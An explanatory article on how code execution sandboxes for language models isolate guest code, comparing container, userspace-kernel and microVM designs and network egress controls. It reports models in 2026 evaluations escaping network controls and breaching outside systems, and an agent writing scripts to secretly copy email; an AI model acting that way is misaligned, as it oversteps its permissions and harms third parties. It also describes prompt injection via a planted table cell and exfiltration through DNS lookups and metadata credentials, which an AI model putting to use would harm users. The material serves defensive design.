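# Code execution sandboxes for language models: what isolation they need and what their documentation should guarantee

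## What is a code execution sandbox, and what must it protect?

A code execution sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change, use and contact while it runs. Sandboxes have become common because many large language models now come with a tool that runs the code they write. The code inside the sandbox is called the guest code, no matter who or what wrote it. The machine and operating system that the sandbox runs on are called the host.

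Providers offer the tool because it helps models do some tasks more accurately. A model that adds up ten thousand numbers in prose will probably get the sum wrong, but it can write a five-line script that gets it right. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with and without a sandbox. With the sandbox, GPT-5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 87.8 to 97.9, but the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, dropped from 46.0 to 32.5, so the gain depends on the model's ability to use the tool well. The drawback is that a computer now executes instructions that no person has checked.

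### One call from start to finish

Suppose an employee of an online shop uploads a table of customer records to an assistant and asks for the average order value in each region, with a chart. The table holds names, email addresses, regions, order values and notes that customers typed into a web form. One cell in the notes column contains an instruction telling the model to send the whole table to an outside address. The table has several thousand rows, and the employee has never seen that one.

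Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the path such a request takes. The assistant's software uploads the file and sends the model the employee's question, a reference to the file and a notice that a code tool is available. The model decides whether code would help. Claude answers simple sums directly and uses code for data analysis, so here it writes a Python script and a command to run it. The model has produced only text so far, so nothing has happened to the table yet.

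Anthropic's servers then run the command in an environment that holds the uploaded file. They return what the program printed, any error messages and a return code, which is zero if the program succeeded. The model uses this result to choose its next step. A first script might print the column names and a few rows, and a second might compute the averages. If a script crashes, the model can rewrite and rerun it as many times as needed. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the documentation of a similar hosted tool, lists this as one of the tool's uses.

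Files are returned separately. Each command in Anthropic's tool gets an empty output directory, and the assistant's software can download any files the command leaves at the top level of that directory. Files written anywhere else stay in the sandbox. The employee receives a paragraph of text and a chart, and may never look at the scripts used to produce them.

Python handles the planted cell like any other string, and the averages do not depend on it. But as soon as a script prints rows that include the cell, its text enters the model's input alongside the employee's question. The model may then follow that text as if the employee had written it, and its next script may do something the employee never asked for. This is called prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction from its user.

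### The provider's machine and the user's own

In the example, the code runs on the provider's computers. A hosted sandbox like this starts out nearly empty, with some software libraries and the files the user chose to upload. The user's other documents are on a different machine.

Coding agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, often run their commands on the developer's own laptop. The model still runs in the cloud, but its commands act on the laptop's files. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex has all of the user's permissions unless something restrains it, so the sandbox has to take permissions away. In its default mode, Codex can read files almost anywhere, write only in the folder where the developer started it, and reach the internet only if the developer allows it. These limits also apply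 to every program that a command starts.

A local sandbox has to be less strict than a hosted one to serve its purpose. For Codex, Wiesen considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine that comes with some editions of Windows. He thought its boundary was much stronger, but rejected it because Codex must work on the developer's actual files and tools, which the virtual machine does not contain.

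The alternative to a local sandbox is to ask the user before each command. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how Codex combines the two. The sandbox limits what Codex can do, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code, warns that users who repeatedly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they approve. It reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

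Some applications give a model both kinds of environment at once. Anthropic warns that Claude then sometimes picks the wrong tool or acts as if the two environments shared files. Readers of documentation can also confuse the two and assume that a statement about the provider's sandbox applies to commands run on the laptop.

### Why guest code counts as hostile

Most guest code is harmless, but a sandbox's designers cannot identify the harmful code in advance, so they have to assume that all of it is harmful. Some of the reasons for this assumption do not involve an attacker.

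Code can do damage by mistake, without anyone intending harm. A script can overwrite the only copy of a customer table, or load so much into memory that the machine stalls. Anthropic's hosted environment limits a runaway script to one processor and 5 GiB of memory. In *Agentic AI Security*, a survey of attacks and defences, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) point out that a badly worded request can lead an agent into dangerous actions with no adversary present. Wiesen similarly notes that many non-malicious programs would have bypassed the weak network limit in his first prototype because they ignored the settings it relied on.

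Another threat is prompt injection, which Chhabra and colleagues divide into a direct form, in which the user is the attacker, and an indirect form, in which the attacker supplies material that the model processes. The customer table is an example of indirect injection, and the attacker could be anyone who has filled in the shop's web form. Filters and special training lower the risk but don't remove it. The survey cites work in which adaptive attacks got past eight defences against indirect injection with a success rate of 50%. A sandbox limits what the resulting code can do, whether or not the model follows the instructions in the cell.

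Guest code also includes code that neither the model nor the user wrote. Programs depend on packages, which are software that other people publish, and a compromised package runs with the same rights as the script that loads it. Models install packages without anyone telling them which ones. In a chemistry task that Cheng and colleagues describe, the model installed a Java runtime and then a library for translating compound names into molecular structures, because the sandbox had neither. A bad package that was in the public Python registry for only about an hour in 2026 ran on 15 real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's hosted tool has no internet access, so Claude can't download packages at run time and can use only the libraries already installed. Users still have to trust the provider's choice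 of libraries.

The last source of hostile code is the model itself, when it acts outside its instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under cybersecurity evaluation circumvented the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It said a misconfiguration had left internet access open in tests that it and its evaluation partner believed were sealed. Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions by their own models during tests, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

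These tests provide little evidence of how often a model would misbehave while averaging order values. In the Anthropic tasks, the models were told to break into a system, and they ran without the safeguards that the company adds to its public products. Anthropic also considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models were mistaken about where they were and mostly followed the exercise's instructions. That seems reasonable, but it is little reassurance for sandbox designers, because the earliest incident dates from April and nobody at Anthropic or its partner knew of the open connection until late July.

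A milder case occurred outside a test range. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour stems from training meant to make models resist prompt injection.

### Four boundaries

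A threat model specifies what is protected, against whom, and under which assumptions. A code execution sandbox must protect against the guest code, for any of the reasons above. The assets it must protect lie behind four boundaries.

| Boundary | What the sandbox should prevent | A failure in the customer-table example |
|---|---|---|
| Guest code and host | Guest code taking over or exhausting the machine that runs it | The script changes system files on the provider's server |
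| One tenant and another | One customer's code reaching another customer's files or programs | The script opens a table that a different company uploaded |
| Guest code and the user's data and credentials | Guest code reaching more of the user's data, or more of the user's powers, than the task needs | The script finds a key to the shop's order database and uses it |
| Sandbox and outside world | Traffic to destinations that nobody approved | The script sends the records to the address in the planted cell |

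A sandbox's isolation from the host depends on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls hardware, files and processes. To open a file or a connection, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call. Sandboxes differ in which kernel handles these calls. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system that still shares the host's kernel. A userspace kernel is a program that handles most of the guest code's system calls itself, so that few reach the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, kept separate from the host by the processor's virtualization features. The name of a product feature is weak evidence of how it isolates code, because product documentation does not always use these terms in these senses. OpenAI, for example, calls the environment of its Code Interpreter a "container" and defines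 that container as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine".

A tenant is one of several customers or users served by the same infrastructure. The boundary between tenants applies to hosted sandboxes. A personal laptop usually has no other tenants, but the user's data is on the host itself, so code that escapes to the host also reaches that data.

A credential is a key, token or role that lets its holder act on another service, which makes it more dangerous to lose than most files. A stolen database key may expose every record that the shop will ever add, not just the records in one table. The guest code must read the table to do its job, so no sandbox can keep the table from the code, and the records have to be protected at the sandbox's boundary with the outside world.

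Egress is traffic that leaves the sandbox. It includes web requests and also DNS lookups, which turn a domain name into a network address by sending a message to another machine. A sandbox may block all egress or allow it only to destinations on an approved list, called an allowlist.

Anthropic's documentation briefly addresses all four boundaries. It states that the sandbox is fully isolated from the host system and from other containers, can access files only in a workspace directory, and cannot make outbound network requests. The last statement is a guarantee in the strict sense, meaning a documented statement about what the sandbox prevents that is precise enough for a test to disprove. One successful outbound request would disprove it. The word "secure", which appears on the same page, is too vague to test. Guarantees sometimes turn out to be false, or at least weaker than they sound.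 For example, the sandbox in Amazon's AgentCore service did not behave as Amazon's documentation described.

### Holding at one boundary and failing at another

Different mechanisms guard the different boundaries, so a sandbox can protect one well and another poorly. In Wiesen's first prototype, Windows itself checked every attempt to write a file, and the guest code could not opt out of the check. To restrict network access, the prototype only changed settings that programs could ignore, a protection Wiesen calls "advisory". The sandbox therefore prevented unwanted changes to files but did almost nothing to stop a program designed to send data out. His redesign runs commands under separate Windows accounts and uses a firewall to cut one of them off from the network, but the user has to grant administrator rights during setup.

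A sandbox can also leave a boundary open on purpose. Cheng and colleagues write that their containers ensure isolation from the host system and make it safe to run the model's code, but the same containers give models access to the internet. Both statements can be true if "safe" means safe for the host. If the customer table were in that environment, the code could send its records out over the internet without harming the host.

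The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July follow the same pattern, except that the boundary was left open by accident. The evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems or customer data, and Anthropic reports no breach there, but the incidents harmed outsiders. A flaw in the filter can have a similar effect. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR found a weakness in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product, that could let agents send data to unapproved destinations.

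Each boundary has a separate mechanism, but a failure at one can weaken another. Anthropic argues that a local sandbox must limit both file and network access, because without network limits an agent under an attacker's influence could send out the keys it can read, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The argument is sound, but Anthropic overstates the protection when it says sandboxing leaves a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". Its sandbox lets the agent write to the current working directory, as it must, and injected code can alter the files there. In the shop's case, that could put a wrong average in a chart that looks normal.

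All four boundaries depend on the sandbox running. If it cannot start, the surrounding software may fail closed (refuse to run the code) or fail open (run the code unprotected). If it fails open, the script that follows the planted cell runs with whatever rights the surrounding software has.

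## How is the code kept away from the host machine?

Sandboxes differ mainly in what handles the guest code's system calls. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts the designs by where the boundary lies: in a kernel that the guest and host share, inside a programming language's runtime, or around a separate kernel for the guest.

The script that computes the shop's average order values must first open the customer table. Without a sandbox, Python does this by making a system call that includes the file's path. The processor switches to the kernel, which finds the file, checks that the user may read it, and returns a number that the script then uses to read the contents. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a flaw in how it handles any one of several hundred system calls could give that control to the program that made the call.

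### Opening a file in five designs

A restricted language interpreter prevents the guest from making system calls. WebAssembly, a portable program format that browsers can run, is the usual example. Its instructions can compute and use the program's own block of memory, but none of them can make a system call. To open the table, the guest calls a function that the surrounding program (the runtime) provides. The runtime checks that the path is in a permitted folder and then makes the system call itself.

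Guest code can reach the host if the WebAssembly runtime has a flaw. For example, the runtime might translate a memory access wrongly and let the guest read outside its block of memory, or one of the functions it offers the guest might mishandle a file path. The runtime is an ordinary program on the host, so the guest then gets whatever rights the runtime had. A WebAssembly program starts quickly but usually computes somewhat more slowly than a native one. Compatibility is a bigger limitation, because many Python libraries contain C code that someone has to rebuild for WebAssembly before a script can use it.

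An operating system can also restrict a single process by attaching rules to it. The process makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, which checks them against those rules. macOS includes a framework for this called Seatbelt, which OpenAI uses for Codex. Linux needs several tools, and *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026) lists three for Codex: bubblewrap, which gives the process its own view of the file system; Landlock, which filters access to files; and seccomp, which restricts the system calls a process can make. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) describes Codex using Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network.

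The split exists because a seccomp filter can't read file paths. It can check which system call the program is making and the numbers passed with it, but a path is text in the program's memory, and the filter gets only the address of that text. It can therefore block every attempt to open a file, but it can't block one file and allow another. Landlock can, because it checks later, once the kernel has found the file the path refers to.

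If the rules allow access to the customer table, the kernel opens it with the same code it would use without a sandbox. This makes the design fast, since each call gains only a short check. It also means that guest code can reach the host through a kernel flaw in any call the rules permit, or through a rule that is wider than its author intended.

Code can sometimes escape a sandbox without any failure in the kernel. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a default profile that lets commands write in the project folder but keeps the `.git` and `.codex` directories inside it read-only, because those hold settings and scripts that can later run with the user's full rights. OpenAI concedes that this doesn't prevent every such escape. A command could alter an installed package in the project folder, and the developer's editor might later run it outside the sandbox.

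OpenAI accepts this so that Codex can work in the environment the developer already has, which would take work to rebuild in a container. (Whether an agent's other tools obey the same rules as its shell commands is a separate matter.)

A container gives the guest a separate environment but still runs it on the host's kernel. Kernel features called namespaces give a group of processes their own file tree, process list and network devices. When the script tries to open the customer table, the host's kernel looks up the path in the container's file tree, where most of the host's files don't exist. A small program, often runc, sets this up and then starts the guest. From then on, the guest makes system calls directly to the host's kernel.

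Guest code can escape to the host if the kernel has a flaw that a containerised process can trigger, or if runc makes a mistake while arranging the file tree. Both kinds of flaw occur in practice. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted four runc flaws published in the two years to 20 May 2026 and classed all four as host escapes. Three of them were published together on 5 November 2025 and involved the handling of mounts, the links that attach files to the container's tree. Mount handling had already led to at least three earlier runc flaws. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws over the same two years. Most of those can't help guest code escape a container, but nobody has classified them individually.

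Containers run nearly any Linux program at close to full speed, which is why they became the standard way to package software long before language models needed sandboxes. Operators usually limit the system calls a container can make with a seccomp filter, and Docker, the most familiar container software, applies one by default. The UK AI Security Institute's SandboxEscapeBench benchmark measures how well models can break out of containers with known flaws.

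gVisor, a userspace kernel that Google develops, puts a program between the guest and the host's kernel. The program is called the Sentry. It intercepts the script's system call and handles it with its own code, written in Go. It keeps its own record of files, directories and permissions, and turns to the host's kernel only when it needs something it can't supply, such as the bytes of the table on disk. A guest that asks which kernel it is running on gets the answer "4.19.0-gvisor", a version that exists nowhere else.

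An attacker first has to find a flaw in the Sentry. Exploiting it gives control of the Sentry's process, which has its own seccomp filter, so the attacker then needs a flaw in the host's kernel that can be reached through the system calls the filter allows. Sending each request through the Sentry slows programs down, especially those that open thousands of small files. The Sentry also doesn't implement everything Linux does, so a program that relies on io_uring, a newer Linux interface for fast input and output, gets a "function not implemented" error.

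A microVM gives the guest its own kernel. The script's request goes to that kernel, which opens the file on a virtual disk, so the host's kernel receives no "open" call. If the data isn't in memory yet, the guest's kernel asks the virtual disk for some blocks. On the host, a program called a virtual machine monitor receives that request. Firecracker, the monitor that Amazon uses for its Lambda and Fargate services, reads the blocks from an ordinary file.

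An attacker who runs as administrator in the guest, or even takes over its kernel, is still confined to the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker needs a flaw in the virtual machine monitor or in the virtualization code of the host's kernel. The Firecracker monitor offers few virtual devices, which leaves fewer places for such a flaw. If an attacker exploits a flaw in Firecracker, a seccomp filter still limits which system calls the compromised process can make to the host's kernel.

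Computation in a microVM runs at nearly full speed, and ordinary Linux programs work because the guest runs an ordinary Linux kernel. However, this second kernel must boot and takes up memory, and the operator needs access to the processor's virtualization features. Handling files is also awkward, because anything the guest needs must be deliberately copied in or shared. Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox for Codex for those reasons.

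Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS, to address this problem of convenience. In his survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own contacts and Georgia Tech's forums, and treats the figure as anecdotal. He then compared SideKernel with similar products on 23 tests of features such as file sharing, and it shared the top result with Docker Sandboxes. The tests check whether a documented feature exists, not whether the isolation boundary holds. Prasakis also acknowledges that he both wrote SideKernel and ran the comparison.

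Of the 22 products Prasakis lists, 12 use only a separate kernel by default, seven use only the host's kernel, and two use a language runtime. The other, Daytona, appears under both shared kernel and microVM. The sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build aren't among the 22. Prasakis places them in the groups that rely on the operating system or on a language runtime, and he thinks those groups dominate in practice.

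He also declines to say that a microVM is always stronger than Seatbelt, because they can fail in different places and which failure matters depends on the threat model. He does rank microVMs above containers because of their architecture, which keeps guest code from reaching the host's kernel directly.

Sandboxes that isolate code in different ways can look identical to a user watching the agent work. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) released three prototypes that run an agent's commands in a Linux sandbox, one using WebAssembly, one Apple Containers and one QEMU, a machine emulator. All three use the same protocols, so Claude Code or Codex can send its commands to any of them.

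### Limits on time, memory, processes and disk

None of this stops a script from using up the resources of the machine it runs on. Linux has a separate feature for that, control groups, which limit how much of each resource a group of processes can use. What happens when the group reaches a limit depends on the resource.

When a group exceeds its memory limit, the kernel kills one of its processes, and the script ends with an error. If the group reaches its processor limit, the kernel only slows it down, so an infinite loop will keep using its permitted share forever unless the provider also sets a deadline for ending the program. A limit on the number of processes stops the group from starting more. Without it, a script that keeps launching copies of itself can use up the host's process numbers, and then nobody on the machine can start anything. A disk quota makes further writes fail once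 it is reached, so a runaway log file can't fill a disk that other work depends on.

The operator of a microVM sets most resource limits before the guest boots, by choosing the number of virtual processors, the memory and the size of the virtual disk. A guest that launches endless processes fills its own kernel's process table, not the host's. However, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that while two microVM products gave each guest roughly half a gigabyte of memory by default, a third, arrakis, gave about 19 gigabytes on a machine with 64 gigabytes. Four arrakis guests using their full allowance would need more memory than that machine has.

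Daytona, the container product tested, has settings for processor, graphics processor, memory and storage, but none for the number of processes. A container especially needs that setting, because the guest's processes are also processes on the host.

### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov provide the most detailed public comparison of these designs in real products. Their preprint, dated 24 May 2026, covers three products built on microVMs (e2b, microsandbox and arrakis), gVisor itself, and Daytona, which used runc containers. They distinguish a product from its engine, the component that isolates the code, because a product's makers can configure a good engine badly or let it go out of date.

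They ran all five on one rented Linux server, created every sandbox with default settings, and compared them on six measures: how much of the host's kernel the engine touches, how much the guest can learn about the host, which extra protections an operator can add, how many flaws are on public record, how soon products adopt fixes, and how thoroughly the engine is tested for unknown flaws, as far as outsiders can see. The first three results come from running the products, although part of the third comes from reading source code. The other three come from public records.

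The threat model covers only a single operator running potentially hostile code on its own machines, such as a company running a coding agent on its own server. It doesn't cover a provider that serves thousands of customers from shared machines.

| Product | Engine and design | Distinct host system calls, light and heavy load | Identifying details leaked, in 28 probes | Risky kernel features within reach, of 14 | Protections an operator cannot add | Engine version at the time of the study |
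|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | Firecracker, microVM | 13 and 13 | 0 | 7 | 0 | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted; undisclosed in e2b's cloud |
| microsandbox | libkrun, microVM | 22 and 25 | 0 | 11 | 0 | Updated every 1 to 3 months |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor, microVM | 5 and 8 | 1 | 12 | 0 | Unchanged for over 471 days |
| gVisor | gVisor, userspace kernel | 33 and 41 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Current |
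| Daytona | runc, container | 57 and 62 | 10 | 11 | 5 | Current by default |

For the column on system calls, Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded which calls the engine made to the host's kernel while the guest ran. The light load printed a word 100 times. The heavy load started Python 100 times and loaded two data analysis libraries each time, much as the customer-table script would. Firecracker used the same 13 kinds of call for both loads, since the guest's kernel handled the extra calls itself. The container used 57 kinds for the light load and 62 for the heavy one.

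The number of different calls is the useful figure, because the total depends on where calls are recorded. Under the heavy load, the total was 1.3 million for gVisor and about 17,000 for Firecracker, but calls that a microVM's own kernel handles don't appear on the host. The study didn't measure speed.

The number of host system calls observed is only a lower limit on how many an attacker could use, because an attacker would look for unusual ones. The engine's seccomp filter sets the upper limit. Firecracker's filter permits 55 calls and the Sentry's permits 84. Cloud Hypervisor filters 32 of its 33 threads (the strands of work within one process), but the number of calls the filter allows is unknown. Microsandbox and Daytona ran with no filter.

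Leaked details matter because an attacker who has the exact kernel and processor version can tell which known flaws to try. The ten details that Daytona leaked included the host's kernel version, the revision of the processor's internal software and the serial numbers of the server's disks, which identify the server for as long as it keeps those disks. Most of these leaks happened because Daytona shares the host's kernel. The leaks elsewhere had smaller causes. Arrakis revealed the processor's brand name because of a setting that an operator can change, and gVisor revealed the host's total memory and hardware model because the Sentry doesn't yet imitate the two files that hold them.

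The figures so far follow the order most engineers would expect, with microVMs ahead of gVisor and gVisor ahead of the container. For the next column, Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose 14 kernel features that past attacks had used and tested from inside each sandbox whether the guest could reach them. These results don't follow the expected order. Arrakis exposed 12 of the features, more than the container did, and gVisor exposed 5.

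Arrakis's score is partly due to how its standard guest image is configured. The image lets an ordinary program use the interface for creating virtual machines, so guest code could start another virtual machine inside its own. Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed that the interface was live but did not create anything with it, and they planned to notify the makers before publishing. They couldn't tell whether the makers had intended to allow this access.

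I would not read 12 against 5 as a measure of distance from the host, though.

Most of those features belong to the guest's own kernel in a microVM, but to the host's kernel in a container. An attacker who exploits one in a microVM gains control of the guest's kernel and still has to get past the monitor to reach the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable. They also credit e2b's lower count to Firecracker's seccomp filter, which is hard to follow, since that filter limits the system calls Firecracker makes to the host and has no effect on those a guest program makes to the guest's kernel.

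The results for added protections need a similar correction, because they make containers in general look weaker than they are. An operator could add every applicable layer to the three microVM products, all but one to gVisor, and all but five to Daytona. Four of those five were unavailable because Daytona started its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off Docker's usual restrictions. The container engine, runc, supports all of the layers when a product enables them, so a container with Docker's ordinary settings would have done better than Daytona did. For layers that were missing by default but could be added, the study established that a way to add them exists but did not test whether the product still works afterwards.

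### Fixes that exist and fixes that arrive

A fix to a sandbox engine protects users only once the products built on that engine adopt it. The engines in the study released fixes quickly. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released each fix on the day they announced the flaw, and runc did so in 15 of 16 cases. gVisor tends to release fixes before announcing flaws, so its users could have had the fixes for four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the announcements.

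Products varied far more. Arrakis had stayed on the same version of Cloud Hypervisor since 4 February 2025, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 newer releases. Two of those fixed serious flaws, one of which the developers said could lead to a full escape from the virtual machine (severity 8.9 out of 10, fixed on 14 May 2026). The self-hosted version of e2b lacked a Firecracker fix from 7 April 2026 for a flaw rated 8.7. Nobody outside e2b can tell which version of Firecracker its cloud service runs. Daytona, which did worst on most other measures, received fixes promptly because its standard installation takes runc from Docker.

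An operator choosing between arrakis and Daytona in May 2026 would therefore have had to choose between arrakis's strong boundary, which had known, unfixed flaws, and Daytona's weak but well-maintained one. These findings go out of date quickly, since one update to arrakis would have changed its result. Prasakis notes that Daytona moved its code into private repositories in June, so outsiders can no longer repeat the Daytona part of the study on the current version.

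### Why an empty record proves little

Libkrun, the engine under microsandbox, had no published flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to rank it because readers could easily conclude from this that it is the safest of the five. Libkrun may have no flaws, though that is improbable for 72,000 lines of code. Its makers may also have repaired flaws without announcing them, or few people may have looked.

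They think the last explanation is the most likely, because they found no sign of fuzzing either. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge amounts of generated input and watching for crashes, and it is one of the main ways to find flaws that reviewers miss. gVisor and the Linux kernel are fuzzed continuously, and the results are public. Firecracker has no public fuzzing of its own, although Amazon may well do it internally.

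Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing programs, but their automatic checks only confirmed that the programs still compiled and never ran them. One of the 18 covered the component that contained the flaw rated 8.9, which the Qubes OS security team found during a manual audit.

The same doubt applies to gVisor's record of three published flaws in two years and no escapes. If its developers find a flaw by fuzzing and fix it quietly, the flaw may never receive a public number. Andronchik and Lokhmakov raise this to explain why none of gVisor's published flaws is credited to a fuzzer, but it also makes the absence of escapes weaker evidence than it looks. It is still better evidence than libkrun's record, because people are known to be looking for flaws in gVisor.

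The study's method was based on Firecracker having no published escape from its virtual machine, but two flaws of that class appeared in 2026. Neither came with a demonstration of a complete takeover. Both were in Firecracker's own software, where its tight seccomp filter does not prevent bugs. A small boundary gives an attacker fewer places to look for mistakes, but some can still remain.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov give no overall ranking, and their evidence wouldn't support one. They didn't carry out any attacks, so all their statements about resistance are inferred from structure and history. They left network controls, credential handling and sandbox management software to other work, and they excluded attacks by one tenant on another, including attacks through the processor. Running test suites against a particular installation would answer different questions.

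### What separate virtual machines still share

Two microVMs on one server have separate kernels, files and memory, but they share a physical processor. Modern processors keep recently used data in caches, small stores that are much faster than main memory. If one guest pushes another guest's data out of a shared cache, the second guest takes longer to read that data again. A program can therefore learn something about what the other guest has been doing by timing its own memory accesses. Engineers call this a side channel because the information leaks through a by-product of the computation rather than through a system call.

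Processors also predict which instructions will come next and execute them early. When a prediction is wrong, they discard the result, but traces can remain in the caches and other internal buffers. The Spectre family of attacks exploits these traces. Neither a guest kernel nor a seccomp filter detects anything unusual, because the attacking program only computes and reads its own memory.

Research suggests that such attacks are a practical concern for the engines in the study. Weissman and colleagues tested them on Firecracker in 2023. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov's summary, one variant leaked data between microVMs although it failed on the same hardware without virtualization. In 2024, Dipta and colleagues used changes in the processor's clock frequency to recognise activity in Docker, gVisor, Firecracker and AMD's encrypted virtual machines.

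Leaks of this kind are usually slow and noisy, so they threaten a short secret such as an encryption key more than a table with several thousand rows. They pose little risk to someone running an agent alone on a private server, and it is reasonable to leave them out of a single-tenant study. The risk is greater for a hosted tool, because a stranger's code may be running on the same processor. The provider can install the processor maker's updates, stop two customers from using the same core at the same time, or give a customer a whole machine, which is the only one of these measures that ends processor sharing. The updates can slow some work down, and the other two measures leave hardware idle.

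## What does "no internet access" mean?

A customer who rents a whole machine doesn't share a processor with other customers, but code on that machine can still send data over the network. Providers therefore often cut sandboxes off from the network and describe them as having "no internet access". The phrase is imprecise because data can enter and leave a sandbox in several ways, and the sandbox can block only some of them.

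### What the phrase may cover

| Path | What happens | The risk in the customer-table example |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections | The guest code contacts another machine | The script uploads the records |
| Incoming connections | Another machine contacts the guest code | The script gives the records to whoever connects |
| Name lookups | The guest code asks for the network address of a domain | The name it asks about contains part of a record |
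| The provider's internal services | The guest code contacts storage or control systems on the provider's own network | A service with its own internet connection passes the records on |
| Cloud metadata address | The guest code asks the cloud platform about the machine it runs on | The answer includes a credential that opens other data |
| Package mirrors | The guest code downloads libraries from a copy of a public registry | A compromised library arrives although the internet is closed |
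| Content from other tools | The model fetches a web page with another tool and copies text from it into a script | New planted instructions arrive with the page |

Outgoing and incoming connections differ only in which machine starts them. Once a connection exists, data can travel both ways. A sandbox that blocks incoming connections but allows outgoing ones can therefore still receive instructions from outside, in the replies to its requests.

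A provider could truthfully write "no internet access" and still let sandboxed code reach the provider's internal services and the metadata address, because traffic to them never touches the public internet. The metadata address is a fixed address, reachable only from inside a cloud machine, where programs can look up details such as their region. On the large cloud platforms, they can often get temporary credentials there too.

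The last row of the table involves no network traffic from the sandbox. The model reads whatever the script prints and also writes the queries that a web search tool sends. If the model follows the instruction in the planted cell, it could copy a customer's email address from the script's output into a search query. The sandbox's network rules don't apply to that query, because the sandbox didn't send it.

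### Why a lookup can carry data

Before a program can contact a domain such as example.com, it has to get the domain's network address from a resolver, a server that answers name lookups. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it passes the query on until it reaches the server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner controls. The query includes the full name, and the program can choose the first part of that name, so it can put a message to the owner there. The message arrives even if the sandbox blocks every connection to the address that comes back.

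A name can have at most about 250 characters, so sending the whole customer table this way would take many lookups, but a database key would fit in one.

Mikhalev (2026), in *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC*, tried this on Amazon's cloud with a virtual private cloud (VPC), a customer's own closed-off network inside the provider's. His VPC had no internet gateway and no public address, but a program inside it could still look up example.com because every VPC comes with a resolver that will look up any public name. The network's routing table, which lists where traffic may go, did not affect these lookups. They failed only once he added a DNS firewall, which makes the resolver refuse names that the customer doesn't need.

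A policy that looks strict can leave the same gap. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the documentation for Vercel Sandbox's network controls, denying all traffic also blocks DNS lookups. But if customers allow only certain ranges of addresses, the code can look up any name, even when all those addresses are private. Vercel warns that code can send data out through these lookups. A customer who wrote a rule meaning "our internal network only" could easily miss this.

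### Four network policies

The strictest common policy gives the guest no network interface, the device through which a system sends and receives traffic. For a container, the host's kernel enforces this by creating a view of the network with no outside connection. For a microVM, the virtual machine monitor leaves out the virtual network card. No traffic filter is needed, and DNS lookups fail along with all other outside traffic. The sandbox is still connected to the provider's software, which needs a channel to send in commands and files and collect the results.

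A provider can block internet access by removing the sandbox's network interface, or by keeping the interface and refusing all traffic through it. Customers can't easily tell from the documentation which method a provider uses. *Create container*, OpenAI's reference page for its hosted containers, lists two kinds of network policy, "disabled" and a list of allowed domains, and "disabled" could describe either method.

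A less strict policy sends traffic through a filtering proxy, which connects the guest only to destinations on an allowlist. Claude Code's local sandbox can reach the internet only through a local channel to a proxy that Anthropic runs outside the sandbox. When a command requests a new domain, the proxy prompts the user to confirm it. Vercel puts its filter on the host and redirects connections and lookups through it, so programs in the sandbox need no special settings (Tuttle, 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*). In Cloudflare's sandboxes, once a developer sets a list of allowed hosts, the proxy refuses all others (Cloudflare, 2026).

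Encryption limits what such a proxy can check. A program that opens an encrypted web connection first sends the site's name unencrypted. Vercel's firewall compares that name with the allowlist and passes the encrypted part along unread. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines, so the encrypted request may be for a different site from the one named. Vercel acknowledges that its firewall doesn't prevent this by default, although many hosting companies reject such requests. The proxy has to decrypt the request to check it. Vercel and Cloudflare support this by making each sandbox trust a certificate created for that sandbox alone.

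Customers can also attach the sandbox to their own private network. The cloud platform then enforces the customer's routing and firewall rules, which determine what the code can reach. In early October, Vercel (2026) announced that its sandboxes could join a customer's dedicated network. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that AgentCore's supposedly closed mode permits DNS lookups and that Amazon recommends a customer-run network to its users. Amazon also recommends a DNS firewall, which Mikhalev's test suggests is necessary.

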